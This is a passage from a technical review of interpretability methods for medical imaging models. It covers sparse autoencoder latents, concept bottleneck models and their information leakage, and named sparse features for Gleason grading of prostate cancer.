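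These tests used only photographs of rabbits and one layer of one language model, with no search for better settings. They undermine the main evidence for the archetypal constraint's stability, but the constraint may have other benefits. In Fel and colleagues' test on collages of known objects, the relaxed version identified the objects with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK. Starting each retraining from the same initial values could give a hospital consistent latents, but that consistency wouldn't show that those latents fit the data better than others.

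For patch vectors, *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) addresses fragmentation within an image. Its structured autoencoder groups patches that are close together and linked by the image model's attention. One penalty encourages a latent to cover a whole region, and another encourages different regions to use different latents. In one layer of Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, the overlap between latents' active patches and coherent regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594.

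On a chest X-ray, the first penalty could help one latent cover a whole effusion. But if a patient had effusions on both sides and the method treated them as separate regions, the second penalty might encourage separate left and right latents instead of the desired general effusion latent.

### Treating a group of latents as the unit

Treating several related latents as one unit may be better. In the 1,000 X-ray example, the general and large-left latents together reach a recall of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the general latent alone. Setting both to zero would also be a fairer test of whether a diagnosis depends on effusion. The GPT-2 results support this approach, because a set of unstable latents covered dimensions that recurred even when the individual latents didn't. A display could still list the individual latents under each group to preserve details such as side and size.

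The simplest way to form such groups is to use labels, as Klotz and colleagues do when they match several latents to one attribute. But this limits the groups to concepts someone has already labeled, and one of the main attractions of a sparse autoencoder is that it might find concepts nobody thought to label. A group chosen to fit a label, such as effusion, may also reproduce the label's errors. And if labels are available, a supervised probe on the original embedding is a strong competitor, since the probes in Klotz and colleagues' tests clearly outperformed the groups.

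Grouping latents without labels can merge different concepts or split a single one. Leask and colleagues linked latents from two dictionaries whenever their directions were similar enough, and treated each connected set as a group. These links can form chains whose ends are dissimilar. If latent B has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with both A and C, then A and C can be almost perpendicular. A chain could therefore connect effusion to atelectasis through "effusion with atelectasis", and turn three fairly clear latents into one mixed group. Grouping latents that are often active together would separate left effusions from right ones, and would probably join effusion with edema.

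A compromise is to group latents using only their directions and activations, which keeps discovery unsupervised, and then use labelled images only to name and test the groups. If a group missed large left effusions because an unrelated-looking latent outside it represented them, the test would show low recall. It would also reveal a group that wrongly joined two findings, since that group would have low precision for either one.

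## Concept bottleneck models, where each unit is assigned a concept

In a concept bottleneck model, training pushes each unit to match a concept chosen in advance. The units therefore don't need to be named afterwards, and they are unlikely to duplicate each other if the list of concepts has no repeats. But training only compares each unit's score with the label for its concept, so a unit can match the label while also carrying other information, or match it by responding to something else in the image.

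### From a knee X-ray to a grade

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) applies the idea to 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. The model predicts the severity of osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 3.

1. An image network turns the X-ray into ten scores, one per concept. Four are for bone spurs, four for hardened bone and two for a narrowed joint space, each in a different part of the knee.
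2. A small second network, the head, computes the grade from these ten scores alone.
3. A clinician who disagrees with a score can replace it, and the head then computes the grade again.

If the model mistakes an artefact for a bone spur, a radiologist can lower the bone spur score and see whether the grade drops. The experiments used stored labels instead of a radiologist. Replacing two of the ten scores with these labels reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

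Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, the head learns from the true concept labels and meets the image network's scores only at test time. In sequential training, the image network learns first, and the head then learns from its scores. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising a combined loss, where λ sets the importance of the concepts:

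L = L(grade) + λL(concepts)

| Model | Error in grade | Average error in concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Trained without concept labels | 0.441 | 0.680 (supervised probe) |

The concept errors are in standard deviations, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. On this task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and its units predicted the concepts better than a probe on an ordinary network did.

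Radiologists assessed bone spurs and hardened bone only in participants who had definite osteoarthritis in at least one knee at some visit. The team set the labels for both features to zero for everyone else. A zero for bone spurs can therefore mean that the knee has none or that the participant never had definite osteoarthritis, and a unit trained on these labels may learn a mix of the two.

### How a correct score can carry the diagnosis

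Leakage is information that a concept unit carries beyond its concept. Suppose a bottleneck with a single unit, for effusion, has to distinguish heart failure from pneumonia. The four groups below are equally common.

| Effusion label | Diagnosis | Unit's score | Score above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Heart failure | 0.9 | Yes |
| Present | Pneumonia | 0.6 | Yes |
| Absent | Heart failure | 0.4 | No |
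| Absent | Pneumonia | 0.1 | No |

The unit classifies every effusion correctly. In these data, knowing whether there is an effusion doesn't help with the diagnosis, so a head that received the true labels would be right half the time. A head that receives the scores can be right every time by treating 0.9 and 0.4 as heart failure. If a radiologist confirms the effusion in a patient with pneumonia and raises the score from 0.6 to 1, the head will probably change a correct diagnosis to heart failure, because the closest score in the training data is 0.9.

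Joint training favors this kind of code. With the usual logarithmic loss, scores of 0.9 for every effusion and 0.1 for every other image give a concept loss of 0.11. The leaky scores raise it to 0.31, but they reduce the diagnosis loss from 0.69 to almost zero. Leaking therefore lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 3.4. A finer code would raise the concept loss less. With scores of 0.9 and 0.89 for effusions, and 0.11 and 0.1 for other images, leaking would lower the total loss unless λ were above about 120, provided the head could detect such small differences.

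Koh and colleagues saw a sign of this on the knee X-rays. When they lowered λ to 0.01, replacing the model's concept scores with the true values slightly increased its error.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) wrote that *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* had attributed leakage to joint training, and they showed that leakage also occurs without joint training. They trained two units to recognise the handwritten digits 4 and 5, using images that contained neither digit, then froze the units and trained a head to predict from their scores whether a digit was odd or even. The true label for both concepts was always "absent", so the head's accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. A unit's score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary of its concept, and some digits look more like a 4 than others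 do. Even concepts defined at random leaked, and adding more of them increased the leakage.

### Measuring what else a unit carries

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested whether each unit's score predicted the other concepts. Their artificial data had three independent concepts, so a pure unit should have an AUC near 1 for its own concept and near 0.5 for the other two. In every model, units exceeded 0.6 for concepts they weren't assigned. In a model with no unit for one concept, each of the other two units predicted that concept with an AUC of about 0.75. That model reached 0.999 on its task, although predictions from the true labels of its two assigned concepts alone could reach at most 0.875.

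Real findings are rarely independent, so a unit that encodes only effusion would still predict edema better than chance. The Oracle Impurity Score accounts for this by comparing how well small trained networks predict each concept from another concept's unit with how well they predict it from the other concept's true label. The entropy measure for chest X-ray latents lacked this baseline.

However, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found that the Oracle Impurity Score was well above zero even for models that pass only zeros and ones to the head. It also varied widely when they repeated it on the same model. They propose a measure based on mutual information, I, which is the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For a unit's score ĉ, its concept label c and the diagnosis y, concepts-task leakage is:

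CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

H(y), the entropy of the diagnosis, is one bit in the effusion example. The score contains the whole bit and the label contains none of it, so CTL is 1, the maximum. A second measure, interconcept leakage, makes the same kind of comparison between pairs of units. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead measures how much information the scores add once the zeros and ones are known, which is also one bit here.

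Ordinary accuracy can miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy and replaced all their concept scores with the true values. The last column shows how far each model then fell short of a head trained on true labels.

| Artificial data | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Shortfall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables of numbers | 99.3% and 99.5% | 99.0% and 99.1% | 0 and 30 points |
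| Simple 2D shapes | 99.3% and 99.2% | 96.5% and 96.5% | 0 and 14 points |
| Simple 3D shapes | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% | 0 and 67 points |

They also tested models that classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant using 18 visual concepts. Models with more concepts-task leakage tended to have a larger shortfall after correction, but the correlation was only moderate (0.49). The Oracle Impurity Score's correlation with the shortfall was −0.06.

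Missing concepts make leakage worse. Removing some of the skin concepts lowered the accuracy attainable from the true concept labels from 99.9% to 84.0%, so a model can gain accuracy in training by passing the missing information through the remaining units. Across all the datasets, models with incomplete concept lists leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons. Sparse autoencoder training doesn't reward this kind of leakage, because the loss doesn't include the diagnosis.

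### The right answer from the wrong evidence

Rounding the scores to zero or one removes the difference between 0.6 and 0.9, but a unit can still get the right value from the wrong evidence. For example, an effusion unit could respond to findings that usually accompany effusions. A similar shortcut is easy with the CUB bird photographs because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels. A network could recognise a blue jay and output the standard list for blue jays without detecting the colour of the crown.

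Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SUB* with 38,400 generated images of birds, each with one attribute substituted, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. For each, they generated two images in parallel, one of the chosen species and one of a bird that naturally has the new attribute, and linked the two processes in the early steps. A vision-language model then filtered the images, and people checked samples.

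| Model | New attribute detected | Removed attribute correctly absent | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 40.8% | 51.6% | 95.9% |
| Joint bottleneck | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.1% |
| Separate network per concept | 0.4% | 100% | 78.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% | 77.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 79.4% |

A concept embedding model represents each concept with a vector instead of a single score. The independent bottleneck still reported the removed attribute in almost half of the images, as it would if it were largely reproducing the species' attribute list. Training on labels for individual photographs didn't solve the problem, since the best model trained this way detected 32.8% of the new attributes.

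Some low scores may have causes other than memorised lists. The separate networks almost never predicted that either the new or the removed attribute was present, which suggests they mostly defaulted to "absent". Generated images may also differ from photographs in ways that affect the units, although people had little trouble recognising the attributes in the same images, so the attributes were visible.

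Koh and colleagues instead changed the background, showing each bird species against one type of scenery in the training images and shuffling the pairings in the test images. The bottleneck models misidentified 48 to 50% of the birds, compared with 63% for a standard model. Koh and colleagues attribute the lower error to species sharing concepts, so that each concept appears against several backgrounds during training. Even so, the concept error was about 7%, compared with 3% in the ordinary bird experiment, so the scenery probably affected the concept units too. By the same reasoning, an effusion unit should depend less on the scanner if it is trained on effusions imaged by many scanners.

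*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) cites an analysis of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a concept's score. The analysis showed that a unit can predict its concept accurately while also relying on features unrelated to that concept. Later work found that concept representations may not correspond to the concept's location in the image.

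Few real datasets have the concept labels that such tests need. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) therefore generate labelled data in *Measuring What Matters*. Researchers can vary the concepts and annotation quality in this data to find out whether a failure comes from the model's design or its data.

### Concepts written by a language model

Some concept bottleneck models need no concept labels. A language model lists the visual signs of each diagnosis, and a model such as CLIP turns each sign's description and each image into a vector. The similarity between the two vectors is the concept score, and a linear head learns to predict the diagnosis from these scores. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) compares several such models on HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion photographs.

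| Model | Accuracy on skin lesions |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the CLIP embedding, no concepts | 83.2% |
| LaBo, concepts from a language model | 81.4% |
| V2C-CBM | 81.1% |
| Res-CBM | 75.7% |
| CLIP, matching images to the names of diagnoses | 58.2% |

LaBo's bottleneck cost only 1.8 percentage points, but this doesn't show that its units encode their concepts. If x is the image embedding and the rows of a matrix T are the embedded phrases, the concept scores are s = Tx. A linear head with weights w then computes:

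w · s = (Tᵀw) · x

A linear head on the phrase scores is a linear classifier on the original embedding. If the list contains as many independent phrases as the embedding has coordinates, the head can reproduce any such classifier, whether the phrases name signs of melanoma or types of fruit. A shorter list restricts the head, but can still pass on much information unrelated to the phrases.

Similarity to a phrase such as "irregular border" might also be a poor guide to whether the border is irregular. CLIP's embeddings contained enough information for 83.2% accuracy, but matching images directly to the names of the diagnoses gave only 58.2% (last row of the table). Gong and colleagues also point out that language models often suggest concepts that no image can show, such as the taste of food. A unit assigned such a concept would still produce a score for every photograph. Their method starts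 from the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) checks for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining. Shuffled labels carry no information about the image or the answer, so a model that still performs well must be getting its information some other way. The paper also compares results from the models' own concept scores with results from idealised ones. It reports that LF-CBM, a bottleneck that needs no concept labels, "leaks strongly" through its continuous scores in these tests.

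*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) checks for leakage another way, by training classifiers on only the concepts least related to the answer, once with predicted scores and once with true labels. If the classifier trained on predicted scores does better, those scores are leaking information about the answer.

SUB shows that models like CLIP can also give the wrong concept a high score. Bader and colleagues had six such models choose one attribute from a group, such as crown colours, or "none". The models chose the new attribute in 39 to 47% of images and the attribute that the edit had removed in 18 to 27%. Guessing would give the new attribute in 9% of images, and people chose it in 92%. These percentages aren't comparable with those in the SUB table, where each unit gave a separate yes or no. They also come from images of birds, and a model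 trained on medical images and reports might do better or worse on findings.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy for leakage is to use hard concepts, which pass only zeros and ones to the head. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, compared these with soft concepts, which pass on the full score, for 112 bird attributes.

| Model | All 112 concepts correct | Species correct |
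|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ at 0.01, the soft model identified 82% of the birds but almost never got the whole list of concepts right. Koh and colleagues, using the same λ, reported an average concept error of only 3%, but with 112 concepts that still means about three errors per bird on average.

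Models with hard concepts had a species accuracy about three percentage points lower than the best soft model. The hard models also had a larger head and trained for longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rounding.

The autoregressive version recovers most of the loss by predicting the concepts one after another, using the earlier predictions for each new one. It can learn, for example, that fur and scales exclude each other. Training took about 4.6 hours, compared with 2.1 for the simpler hard model and 0.9 for the soft ones. The autoregressive design also means that the model predicts a concept partly from others that usually occur with it. In a chest X-ray model, an edema prediction could raise the probability of an effusion even if the image shows no effusion.

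Hard (yes-or-no) concepts may not stop all leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random ones could carry more information about the images than expected.

Another remedy is to give the missing information its own route. Havasi and colleagues add unnamed units, called a side channel, and estimate how complete the named concepts are:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Here c is the set of named concepts and x is the image. C is 1 if the concepts contain all the image's information about the answer, and 0 if they contain none of it, as in the effusion example. In tests, the side channel closed the accuracy gap with soft models when concepts were missing, and corrections still worked. The user can also switch off the side channel and get a less accurate prediction from the named concepts alone.

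Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when the concept list is incomplete, and that it is harmless if the information about each concept stays in a known part of the representation. The paper offers this condition as a possible formal definition of monosemanticity. In its main test, which used only 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with 500 additional unnamed units identified 73.3% with almost the same concept accuracy.

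Some leaky models in that study barely improved when they received corrected concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga fixed this by adding a loss term that trains the head to give the right answer when all the concept scores are true. The resulting model also gave its largest weights to nearly the same concepts as the model without leakage. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the model without leakage.

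However, this comparison leaves out the combined effect of the smaller weights. Hundreds of unnamed units with small weights could together outweigh five named ones, and a clinician would see only the named ones.

Training methods that make expert correction effective tend to lower accuracy when nobody intervenes. On the knee X-rays, the independent model did best once all ten concepts were correct, but slightly worse than the others without corrections. On the bird images, Koh and colleagues made a joint model respond better to corrections by having its head use probabilities instead of unbounded scores, but this raised its error without corrections from 19.9% to 22.4%.

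Parisini and colleagues found that a model whose accuracy falls after correction must be leaking, but an improvement doesn't prove that the units are pure, because concept embedding models can leak heavily and still improve. Interpreting the published gains also requires assuming that the corrections are right. Most of the reference concept values for the knees came from a single radiologist, and a second radiologist might have corrected some scores differently.

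## Sparse latents tied to expert labels and used for diagnosis

Several systems combine sparse autoencoders with concept bottlenecks, so that the named concepts come from what the image model already represents. Most train an autoencoder first, name its latents and then predict the answer from the named latents. One system for grading prostate cancer also uses pathologists' labels to change the latents themselves.

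### Bottlenecks built from discovered latents

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) developed an early version of this approach for everyday photographs in *Discover-then-Name*. They trained an autoencoder with 8,192 latents on CLIP embeddings. They then named each latent with whichever of 20,000 common English words had the text embedding most similar to the latent's direction. A linear classifier on the latents identified 72.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 73.3% for a classifier on the original embeddings.

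This method keeps every latent, even when the closest word fits it poorly. To test the names, 22 people rated 15 latents, split equally between those whose directions matched their words closely, moderately and poorly. For each latent, they looked at 12 of the images that activated it most strongly and judged whether these shared a concept and whether the word described it. The latents scored better than CLIP's own neurons, but the ratings fell as the match got worse, and Rao and colleagues conclude that some latents have no consistent meaning.

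Different latents can also get the same name. Two latents were both called "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding these two terms to the word list gave each latent its own name, while removing "bridges" produced names such as "prague" and "lisbon". A medical word list with only "effusion" could hide the difference between free fluid and fluid trapped in pockets. *MedConcept* also names latents by text similarity. Its evaluation leaves out images in which no latent exceeds the activation threshold, so a finding that activates no latent doesn't lower the score.

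Gong and colleagues use latents only to suggest concepts. A vision-language model describes the 20 images that activate a latent most strongly, and a language model turns these descriptions into ten candidate phrases. The language model also scores each phrase from 1 to 10, and is instructed to favour visible features that distinguish the classes and to avoid shortcuts such as the background. The method drops phrases that score 6 or lower and selects a subset of the rest that can rebuild the image embeddings. It then expresses each image as a weighted sum of the phrases' text embeddings, and these weights are the concept scores.

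The final prediction therefore doesn't use the latents. Even if a latent is perfectly monosemantic, the phrase derived from it could still get a high weight on images without that feature. Dropping a phrase about the background also doesn't remove the background from the embedding, because the remaining phrases can carry some of the same information. Many phrases could do this, since the search for the best number of phrases per image starts at 650, while the published explanations show only the top three.

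On skin lesions, the method matched LaBo's accuracy of 81.4%. In the published examples, "mix of brown, black, gray colors" is among the top three phrases for both a basal cell carcinoma (a skin cancer) and an ordinary mole. In a survey, 39 volunteers rated the explanations mostly visible and accurate, but the survey covered images of birds, flowers, food and other everyday subjects, not skin lesions. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose models may struggle to describe skin tumours in specific terms.

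### Discarding weak latents and adding missing concepts

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the better latents and trained new units for concepts the dictionary lacked. They started with 65,536 latents for CLIP and tested each in two ways. First, they named the latent with an automatic tool, CLIP-Dissect, which compared its activations across many images with CLIP's similarity scores for each term in a list and chose the best match. They then strengthened the latent while LLaVA processed a blank white image, prompted LLaVA for a one-word description, and compared that word with the name.

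Of the latents, 18.8% scored above average on both tests and 36.3% scored below average on both. Because the cut-offs are averages, these figures don't show how many latents meet a fixed standard. The team kept the best 30,000 latents and discarded the other 54%.

The new units represent requested concepts that no latent was named after. They are trained on CLIP's estimates of which concepts an image contains, so they need no human labels but can reproduce CLIP's mistakes. The table shows the average scores.

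| Units | Match with name | Effect on LLaVA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All original latents | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Discarded latents | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept latents | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New concept units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Kept latents and new units | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Discarding latents accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The kept latents alone have a name score of 0.238, and adding the new units raises it only to 0.244. Some improvement was inevitable, because the team selected latents using the same kinds of scores that it later reported. The MonoSemanticity score, which was not used in the selection, rose only from 0.517 to 0.556. The new units' name score is also high partly because they were trained to match one version of CLIP and then tested against a larger one. In one example, strengthening the "canine" unit made LLaVA answer "computer".

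The results also show that it means little for a dictionary to "cover" a concept. CLIP-Dissect assigned 96.3% of the terms in a 1,197-term list to at least one latent, but it had to give each of the 65,536 latents a term from the list, an average of 55 latents per term. With a list of 4,729 ImageNet concepts, the share of terms used fell to 72.8%.

### Chest X-rays and tissue slides

In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried to find latents that matter for diagnosis by training transcoders on the internal activations of a chest X-ray classifier. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but predict one set of activations from another. Each transcoder predicted the classifier's activations from the embeddings of an X-ray and its written report. The team trained 100 transcoders with 15,000 latents each, for a total of 1.5 million.

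Tang and colleagues kept about 5,000 latents, or one in 300, although an earlier passage of their paper gives the number as 500 to 1,000. Each latent had to be active on between 0.1% and 50% of the training images, and the ten images that activated it most strongly, along with their reports, had to look consistent. A manual review gave priority to clinically relevant latents. Tang and colleagues call the resulting latents monosemantic but have not yet given them written names. They plan to name them with a language model and have radiologists check the explanations for 100 test cases.

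The collection probably contains duplicates. Each transcoder was trained on a random 95% of the same data, so all 100 could have a latent for a common finding such as an effusion. Of the 5,000 latents, 600 are for the pleura, the lining around the lungs, which is far more than the number of pleural findings radiologists usually name. The lower limit on activity would exclude a latent for a finding present in one of every 2,000 X-rays.

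The diagnostic labels come from reports that the transcoders also receive as input. As with MAIRA-2, a latent could therefore respond to the report's wording rather than to the X-ray.

*Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025) describes ProtoMIL, a pathology system with far fewer latents to name. Its dictionary has 2,048 latents, trained on 7.7 million patches from lymph node and prostate slides, but only 74 were ever active. To classify a slide, ProtoMIL assigns each patch an importance weight, adds up each latent's weighted activations and passes the totals to a linear classifier. It can therefore calculate exactly how much each latent contributed to the answer.

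So few latents were active that experts could look at all of them. Pathologists named latents from the ten patches that activated each one most strongly. Based only on the strongest activations, a pathologist judged 75% of the latents monosemantic on the lymph node slides and 86% on the prostate slides.

The latents' names helped identify shortcuts. Three of the ten latents that contributed most to the prostate classifier represented blur or the edge of the tissue. Sun and colleagues set the artefact latents to zero and retrained the classifier. Accuracy stayed at 91.6% on the prostate slides and rose from 90.7% to 92.6% on the lymph node slides, although the AUC fell slightly on both.

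| System | Latents at the start | What it kept | Source of the names | Test of the names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | 8,192 | All latents | Closest English word | 22 people rated 15 latents |
| Gong and colleagues | Four times the embedding's length | Phrases scoring above 6 | Language model | 39 people rated everyday images |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | 65,536 | 30,000 latents | Best match on a list | Automatic scores |
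| Tang and colleagues | 1.5 million | About 5,000 latents | None yet | None yet |
| Sun and colleagues | 2,048 | 74 active latents | Pathologists | A pathologist judged the strongest patches |

### Teaching latents to recognise six tissue structures

*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* tests its named latents much more thoroughly. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape of its glands, using Gleason patterns from 3 (least aggressive) to 5 (most aggressive). Pattern 3 has well-formed glands. Pattern 4 includes poorly formed glands, fused glands, and cribriform glands, which have several holes like a sieve. In pattern 5, the tumour grows in cords or solid groups, sometimes with dead tissue at the centre (comedonecrosis).

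The labels come from *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025). Three pathologists outlined the structures they saw in each of 1,015 small tissue samples, called cores. Kappa for agreement on the Gleason patterns ranged from 0.23 to 1.00 across groups of readers. The readers also saw an earlier consensus grade for each core, so their labels for the structures aren't fully independent of it, although they were free to disagree with it.

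The Gleason system links latents to these labels in five steps.

1. Divide the tissue into squares 0.032 mm wide and compute 1,536 numbers for each with UNI2-h, a pathology foundation model.
2. Train a Matryoshka autoencoder with 2,048 latents on squares from 4,048 biopsy slides, with about 48 latents active per square.
3. For each structure and each square in 812 of the labelled cores, calculate the share of the three readers who marked it. If two of them outlined a cribriform gland there, the share is 0.67.
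4. Predict these shares from the latents. Every combination of a latent and a structure has a gate, and a closed gate keeps the latent out of that prediction.
5. Train the gates, the predictions and the autoencoder together. A latent joins a structure's set if its gate ends above 0.5.

The loss in the last step is:

L = R(cores) + R(biopsies) + 4V + 3G/18,432

The two R terms are reconstruction errors, and the one for biopsies keeps the autoencoder suited to the slides it was first trained on. V is the error in predicting the readers' votes, and G is the expected number of open gates, out of 18,432 (2,048 latents times nine labelled structures). Three of the nine structures had too few labelled squares for reliable results, so the system uses only the other six.

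Opening one more gate adds only 0.00016 to the loss, so it is worthwhile if it lowers V by more than 0.00004. A structure can therefore easily end up with many latents that each improve the prediction slightly. The loss also allows a latent to respond to more than one structure. A latent in two sets adds the same penalty as two latents in one set each, and it counts less toward the limit on active latents.

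### 89 memberships and 69 latents

The six sets have 89 members in total but contain only 69 different latents, because some latents belong to more than one set. The other 1,979 latents remain unnamed.

The team measured how specific each latent is by its lift, which is the average of readers' votes for a structure weighted by the latent's activation, divided by the unweighted average. If votes for cribriform glands average 0.10 over all squares but 0.32 when squares are weighted by a latent's activation, the latent's lift for cribriform glands is 3.2. The fourth column of the table counts the latents whose lift is highest for their own structure. The last two columns show how well a set's map, the sum of its activations, detects the structure in cores whose readers played no part in training the map.

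| Structure | Gleason pattern | Latents | Highest lift for own structure | AUC of the map | Range over seven runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed glands | 3 | 16 | 16 | 0.921 | 0.919–0.924 |
| Cribriform glands | 4 | 24 | 20 | 0.899 | 0.898–0.900 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 4 | 17 | 10 | 0.759 | 0.759–0.763 |
| Cords | 5 | 15 | 14 | 0.949 | 0.947–0.950 |
| Solid groups | 5 | 12 | 3 | 0.943 | 0.938–0.946 |
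| Comedonecrosis | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.719 | 0.719–0.860 |

Both problems from unsupervised dictionaries remain. Twenty-four latents share the name "cribriform glands", which doesn't show how they differ. They might respond to different gland sizes, to different parts of a gland or to tissue that often surrounds one.

Mixing is most obvious in pattern 5. Its three sets contain 32 latents in total, but only 20 different ones, and 15 of those 20 are in the set for cords. Nine of the 12 latents for solid groups follow another structure more closely than they follow solid groups. The team attributes this to the structures occurring together in the readers' drawings.

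Disagreement between readers could have the same effect. If one reader outlines cords in a square and another outlines a solid group, both structures get a share of 0.33, and a single latent active there helps predict both. Measuring the latents only on squares where all three readers chose the same structure would show how much of the mixing remains.

Like the cell-type measures for other pathology latents, lift can't detect a response to anything outside its list, such as healthy glands.

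### Detection in other tissue collections

The maps also worked on images from other sources without retraining. For cribriform glands in biopsies from another hospital, the sum of the 24 latents had an AUC of 0.849. The AUC was 0.789 when the test included only pattern 4 tissue, which required separating cribriform glands from other pattern 4 structures. A neural network trained on the full embeddings with the same labels reached 0.822 and 0.746 on these two tests. The test set covered only 21 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.849 runs from 0.723 to 0.984, so these figures don't establish which method is better.

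For pattern 5, the system takes the highest value from the three maps in each square. On 101 held-out cores, the AUC was between 0.846 and 0.919, depending on which of six pathologists provided the reference. The AUC of a simpler classifier on the full embeddings varied much more, from 0.540 to 0.968. Because the maps are combined, confusing cords, solid groups and comedonecrosis doesn't count as an error. So the result supports the name "pattern 5" for the 20 latents together, but not the three more specific names.

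A separate network assigns grades using all 2,048 latents, so grade information doesn't have to leak through the named units, as it can in a concept bottleneck. On slides from a Leica scanner, the network's agreement with three pathologists, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.746 to 0.804, compared with 0.751 to 0.836 between the pathologists. On Hamamatsu scans of the same biopsies, its agreement with two of the three fell to 0.660 and 0.634. The named latents also accounted for less of the activation in tumour tissue on these scans, 31% compared with 38%.

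### Switching off the named latents

The team tested whether the grading network uses the named latents by setting them to zero and counting how many squares the network still assigned to each Gleason pattern. For comparison, they also zeroed 20 random sets of unnamed latents for each pattern, each with as many latents as the named set and active about as often.

| Gleason pattern | Latents switched off | Change, named latents, 506 slides | Change, named latents, 100 slides | Change, random sets, 100 slides |
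|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.6% | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −48.7% | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −89.9% | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The named latents matter far more than the random ones, but the comparison somewhat favours the named latents because the random sets matched them in how often they were active, not in how strongly. The 69 named latents make up 3.4% of the dictionary but account for a median of 42% of the activation in tumour tissue. A stricter test would switch off unnamed latents that activate as strongly in tumours.

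Switching off the latents for well-formed glands raised the number of squares assigned to pattern 4 by 52% and to pattern 5 by 19%, so loss of signal alone can't explain the whole effect. Well-formed glands apparently make the network less likely to assign a higher grade. A pathologist using this test on a slide would need to know that switching off latents can make the cancer look more aggressive.

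About half of the pattern 4 squares kept their label when all 34 latents were turned off, so the network must also use unnamed latents to recognise this pattern. The team suggests that some of the remaining evidence comes from glomeruloid glands, one of the three structures without a set. A display of only the named maps would leave out much of the basis for a pattern 4 grade.

The results for single structures are harder to interpret. Switching off the five comedonecrosis latents removed 65% of the pattern 5 squares. If these latents responded only to comedonecrosis, switching them off should mainly affect tissue that contains it. The large drop suggests that they carry more general evidence for pattern 5, which is consistent with their overlap with the set for cords.

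### Reliable groups with unclear members

The cribriform results show that a group of latents can detect a concept well, and that the grading network can depend on that group, even if no single latent matches the concept. Switching off the 24 latents removed 32% of the pattern 4 squares. But four of the 24 follow another structure more closely, and the tests of the map don't show how much each of the others contributes. A pathologist therefore has good reason to trust the map, but not to interpret a single active latent as "cribriform gland".

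For similar reasons, Qin and colleagues represent a concept in their image edits with all the latents instead of just one. They average each latent's activation over the ten tiles that most strongly activate one chosen latent.

The repeated runs also support treating the group as the unit. Four of the seven runs started from the same autoencoder, and the other three from separately trained ones. Separately trained autoencoders often learn different latents, as the results on random seeds showed, but the AUC of five of the six maps varied by less than 0.01. Different latents can therefore probably produce the same map, although a stable AUC doesn't prove that the maps highlight exactly the same squares.

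Comedonecrosis was the exception, with an AUC that ranged from 0.719 to 0.860 between runs. It has the smallest set, and the team expects that more labels from several readers would help. Studies have linked comedonecrosis to worse outcomes after surgery, so if its map also highlights other pattern 5 tissue, a pathologist could wrongly conclude that the patient has this additional risk. With the current latents, it would be safer to display only the combined pattern 5 map.

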